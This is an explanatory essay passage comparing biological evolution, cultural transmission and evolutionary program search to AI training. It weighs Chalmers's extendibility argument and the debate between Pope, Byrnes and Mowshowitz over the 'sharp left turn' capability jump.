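Embryo selection suggests that extendibility can be a matter of degree. Chalmers allows that genetic engineering might make human reproduction extendible, but only choosing among more embryos would soon bring diminishing returns, because the best of *N* candidates improves slowly as *N* grows. A developer who breeds programs faces the same diminishing returns but has more ways around them. Besides adding candidates, the developer can shorten the generations, change the encoding, improve the test or replace the variation operator. For example, replacing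 random mutation with a language model made it practical to evolve programs hundreds of lines long.

None of this guarantees that a particular search can go further. AIDE², the system that rewrites research agents, found nothing better in its last 14 attempts. Chalmers mentions the possibility that human intelligence is a local maximum with no easy path upwards, though he finds it implausible. A more practical difficulty is that to breed programs beyond the human level, a developer needs a way to rank candidates that are all better than the developer. Ranking them is easy if the task is to make code run faster or to write proofs that a computer can check, but much harder if it is to give good advice on foreign policy.

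Chalmers's claim is also conditional: if artificial evolution produced human-level AI, extending it would probably take AI further. If a search had already reached that level, we would know that its encoding and tests were good enough to sustain a very long series of improvements. We don't know this about today's searches, so the extendibility of evolutionary search is little evidence about whether it will reach the human level.

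### Knowledge that outlives its owner

People 100,000 years ago had much the same anatomy and intelligence as people today, and they made stone tools. Their descendants have built nuclear weapons and travelled to the Moon. Most of that difference in technology must come from culture, which lets each generation start from what earlier ones worked out.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope tried to estimate how much faster culture changes than genes. He assumed that a brain adjusts itself twice a second. Over a generation of 20 years, one person's brain then makes about 1.2 billion adjustments, while natural selection adjusts the species once. In most animals, nearly all of this learning disappears when the animal dies. If people pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

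The figure is only illustrative, because it treats one adjustment in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, and Pope assumed the fraction that survives rather than measuring it. But even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, culture would still be a hundred times as fast.

How long knowledge lasts depends heavily on how accurately people copy it. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives the example of a skill that each learner has a 90% chance of copying correctly, which survives about ten steps on average. At 95% it survives twenty, and by the same formula, at 99% it survives a hundred. A small improvement in teaching or language could therefore have let knowledge start to build up quite suddenly. Programs are already past this threshold, since a computer can copy them any number of times without error.

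It's less clear why other animals never crossed it. Many of them learn from their parents, and in parts of a monkey's brain about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it watches another do the same. If passing on knowledge was so valuable and animal brains were already equipped for it, natural selection should have favored more of it long before there were people. Perhaps other species can pass on only a fixed amount, so the head start doesn't grow from one generation to the next. Or perhaps the decisive change was language, or larger groups with more people to learn from. Nobody knows, and this weakens any attempt to apply the lesson to AI.

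Set side by side, human generations and generations of programs differ on nearly every point that affects speed:

| | People | Programs in an evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| What offspring inherit | Half of each parent's genes; knowledge only through learning | The parent's code, and its trained parameters if the developer copies them |
| Accuracy of copying | Genes reshuffled in every child | Exact, apart from deliberate changes |
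| Strength of selection | Parents differ very little from the average | As few as one in a thousand or a million become parents |
| Length of a generation | 25 to 30 years | Milliseconds to months |
| Source of most recent gains | Culture, schooling and health | Depends on the search; often a language model trained on human text |

Programs have the advantage in the first four rows, so the slow pace of human genetic change is no reason to expect selection on programs to be slow. But as the last row indicates, the most dramatic part of human progress didn't come from selection on genes, so we can't use it to predict what selection on programs would achieve.

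Some methods already combine selection with the inheritance of knowledge. In population-based training, poorly performing models copy the weights of better ones, including what those models have learned. AlphaEvolve keeps an archive of earlier programs, which a language model reads when writing new ones.

### Does AI training resemble evolution or a single life?

The most common way to build AI today is to train one large model by gradient descent. Some writers on AI safety compare gradient descent to natural selection and the trained model to the human brain. They argue that people's abilities rose sharply once their brains could learn from one another, and they expect trained models to make a similar jump. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute named this jump the "sharp left turn".

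The neuroscience and AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks this comparison matches up the wrong things. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), he compares evolution to the engineers who write the code for training a model, the genome to that code, a person's lifetime of learning to running the code, and an adult to the trained model (Byrnes, 2021).

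Byrnes argues that people are unlikely to build general intelligence by having an outer loop discover a learning algorithm that nobody understands, though he doesn't deny that this is possible in principle. Automated search suits programs that are quick to run and too complicated to write by hand, such as a rule for recognising trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few simple principles, and running one may occupy a supercomputer for weeks. He estimates that if each trial lasts months, the outer loop will collect only dozens of bits of information, which is enough to adjust some settings but not to design a new learning algorithm.

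The arithmetic of selection roughly supports his view. By Worden's estimate, a search with month-long generations could need more than 80,000 years to design an animal brain. A search could be faster if short trials predicted the results of long ones well.

Byrnes also cited history, writing that people had directly invented every familiar learning algorithm. AutoML-Zero had evolved a learning program the year before, but it is only a partial exception because everything important in that program was already known. Last, Byrnes argued that if a neural network has to sort a list and nobody planned for this, training may produce a clumsy substitute made of matrix multiplications, which runs far more slowly than ordinary sorting code. This objection applies to searches over a network's parameters, but much less to searches over program text, because the programs can call an ordinary sorting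 function.

Pope reaches a similar view by comparing how evolution and AI developers use computing. Under evolution, each brain went through billions of steps of learning, then nearly all of that learning was lost and the genes changed slightly. Developers find that they get the most ability from a given amount of computing by training one big model, instead of dividing the computing among millions of small ones with slightly different designs. OpenAI predicted some results of GPT-4's final training run from models that used between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the computing. Pope doubts that all of the tuning experiments for GPT-4 together took as much computing as the final run.

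Developers often train new models from scratch, which resembles the waste that culture ended in humans. Pope replies that reusing earlier training would save little, because each leading model uses so much more computing than the last. If every new model uses five times as much computing as the one before, all its predecessors together used only a quarter as much as it does. Even perfect reuse of their training could not produce a jump like the one that culture produced in people.

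*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) summarises this by calling current training "a single, continuous lifetime". That doesn't describe a search that trains thousands of candidates from scratch, scores them and deletes most of them. Such a search has the same two loops as natural selection, and Pope's criticism fully applies to it, because nearly all its computing goes into learning that it discards. His argument is therefore a reason for developers to avoid evolutionary search over learners, or at least to let offspring keep what their parents learned.

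In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) objects that Pope claims too much. He argues that if human abilities had grown smoothly over millions of years, people would think a sudden jump in AI less likely, so the sudden jump that did happen in human abilities must be some evidence for one in AI. He also questions whether AI lacks a counterpart to culture. Pope accepts that AI systems could speed up AI research or gather their own training data, and Mowshowitz sees this as much like people working out how to teach one another.

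Pope answered that an observation supports a theory only if that observation would have been less likely if the theory were false. In his view, culture alone made the human jump almost certain, whether or not learning systems have a general tendency to jump. Suppose the jump was certain if there is such a tendency and 90% likely if there isn't. Observing the jump then raises the odds of a general tendency by only a ninth. If the jump was 50% likely without the tendency, the odds double. Pope's reasoning is sound, but his confidence depends on knowing why culture took off in people, and the monkeys are a reason to doubt that anyone knows this.

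Readers of Pope's essay later raised the harder case of recent models, which may reason at great length before they answer. A great deal of reasoning can then go into each training update, an arrangement Pope had compared to fitting landmines as hubcaps. One reply was that training can adjust a model in response to the reasoning itself, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also keeps its parameters when a piece of reasoning ends, so it doesn't have to start learning from scratch as a newborn animal does.

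Byrnes returned to the question in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thinks Pope's account of culture leaves out too much. He argues that people have to reject bad ideas and keep building on good ones, as well as pass ideas on quickly. Evolution does this by trial and error alone, whereas mathematicians relied on a sense of which ideas were plausible. They built up their subject for centuries without a computer to check their proofs, and that sense improved as they worked.

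Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that publicly available models could not yet do all of this to any significant degree, but that this might soon change. Search systems with archives now supply much of this from outside the model, although most of the judgement comes from a test that a person usually has to write. People have also made progress across generations in subjects such as law and philosophy, for which nobody has written such a test.
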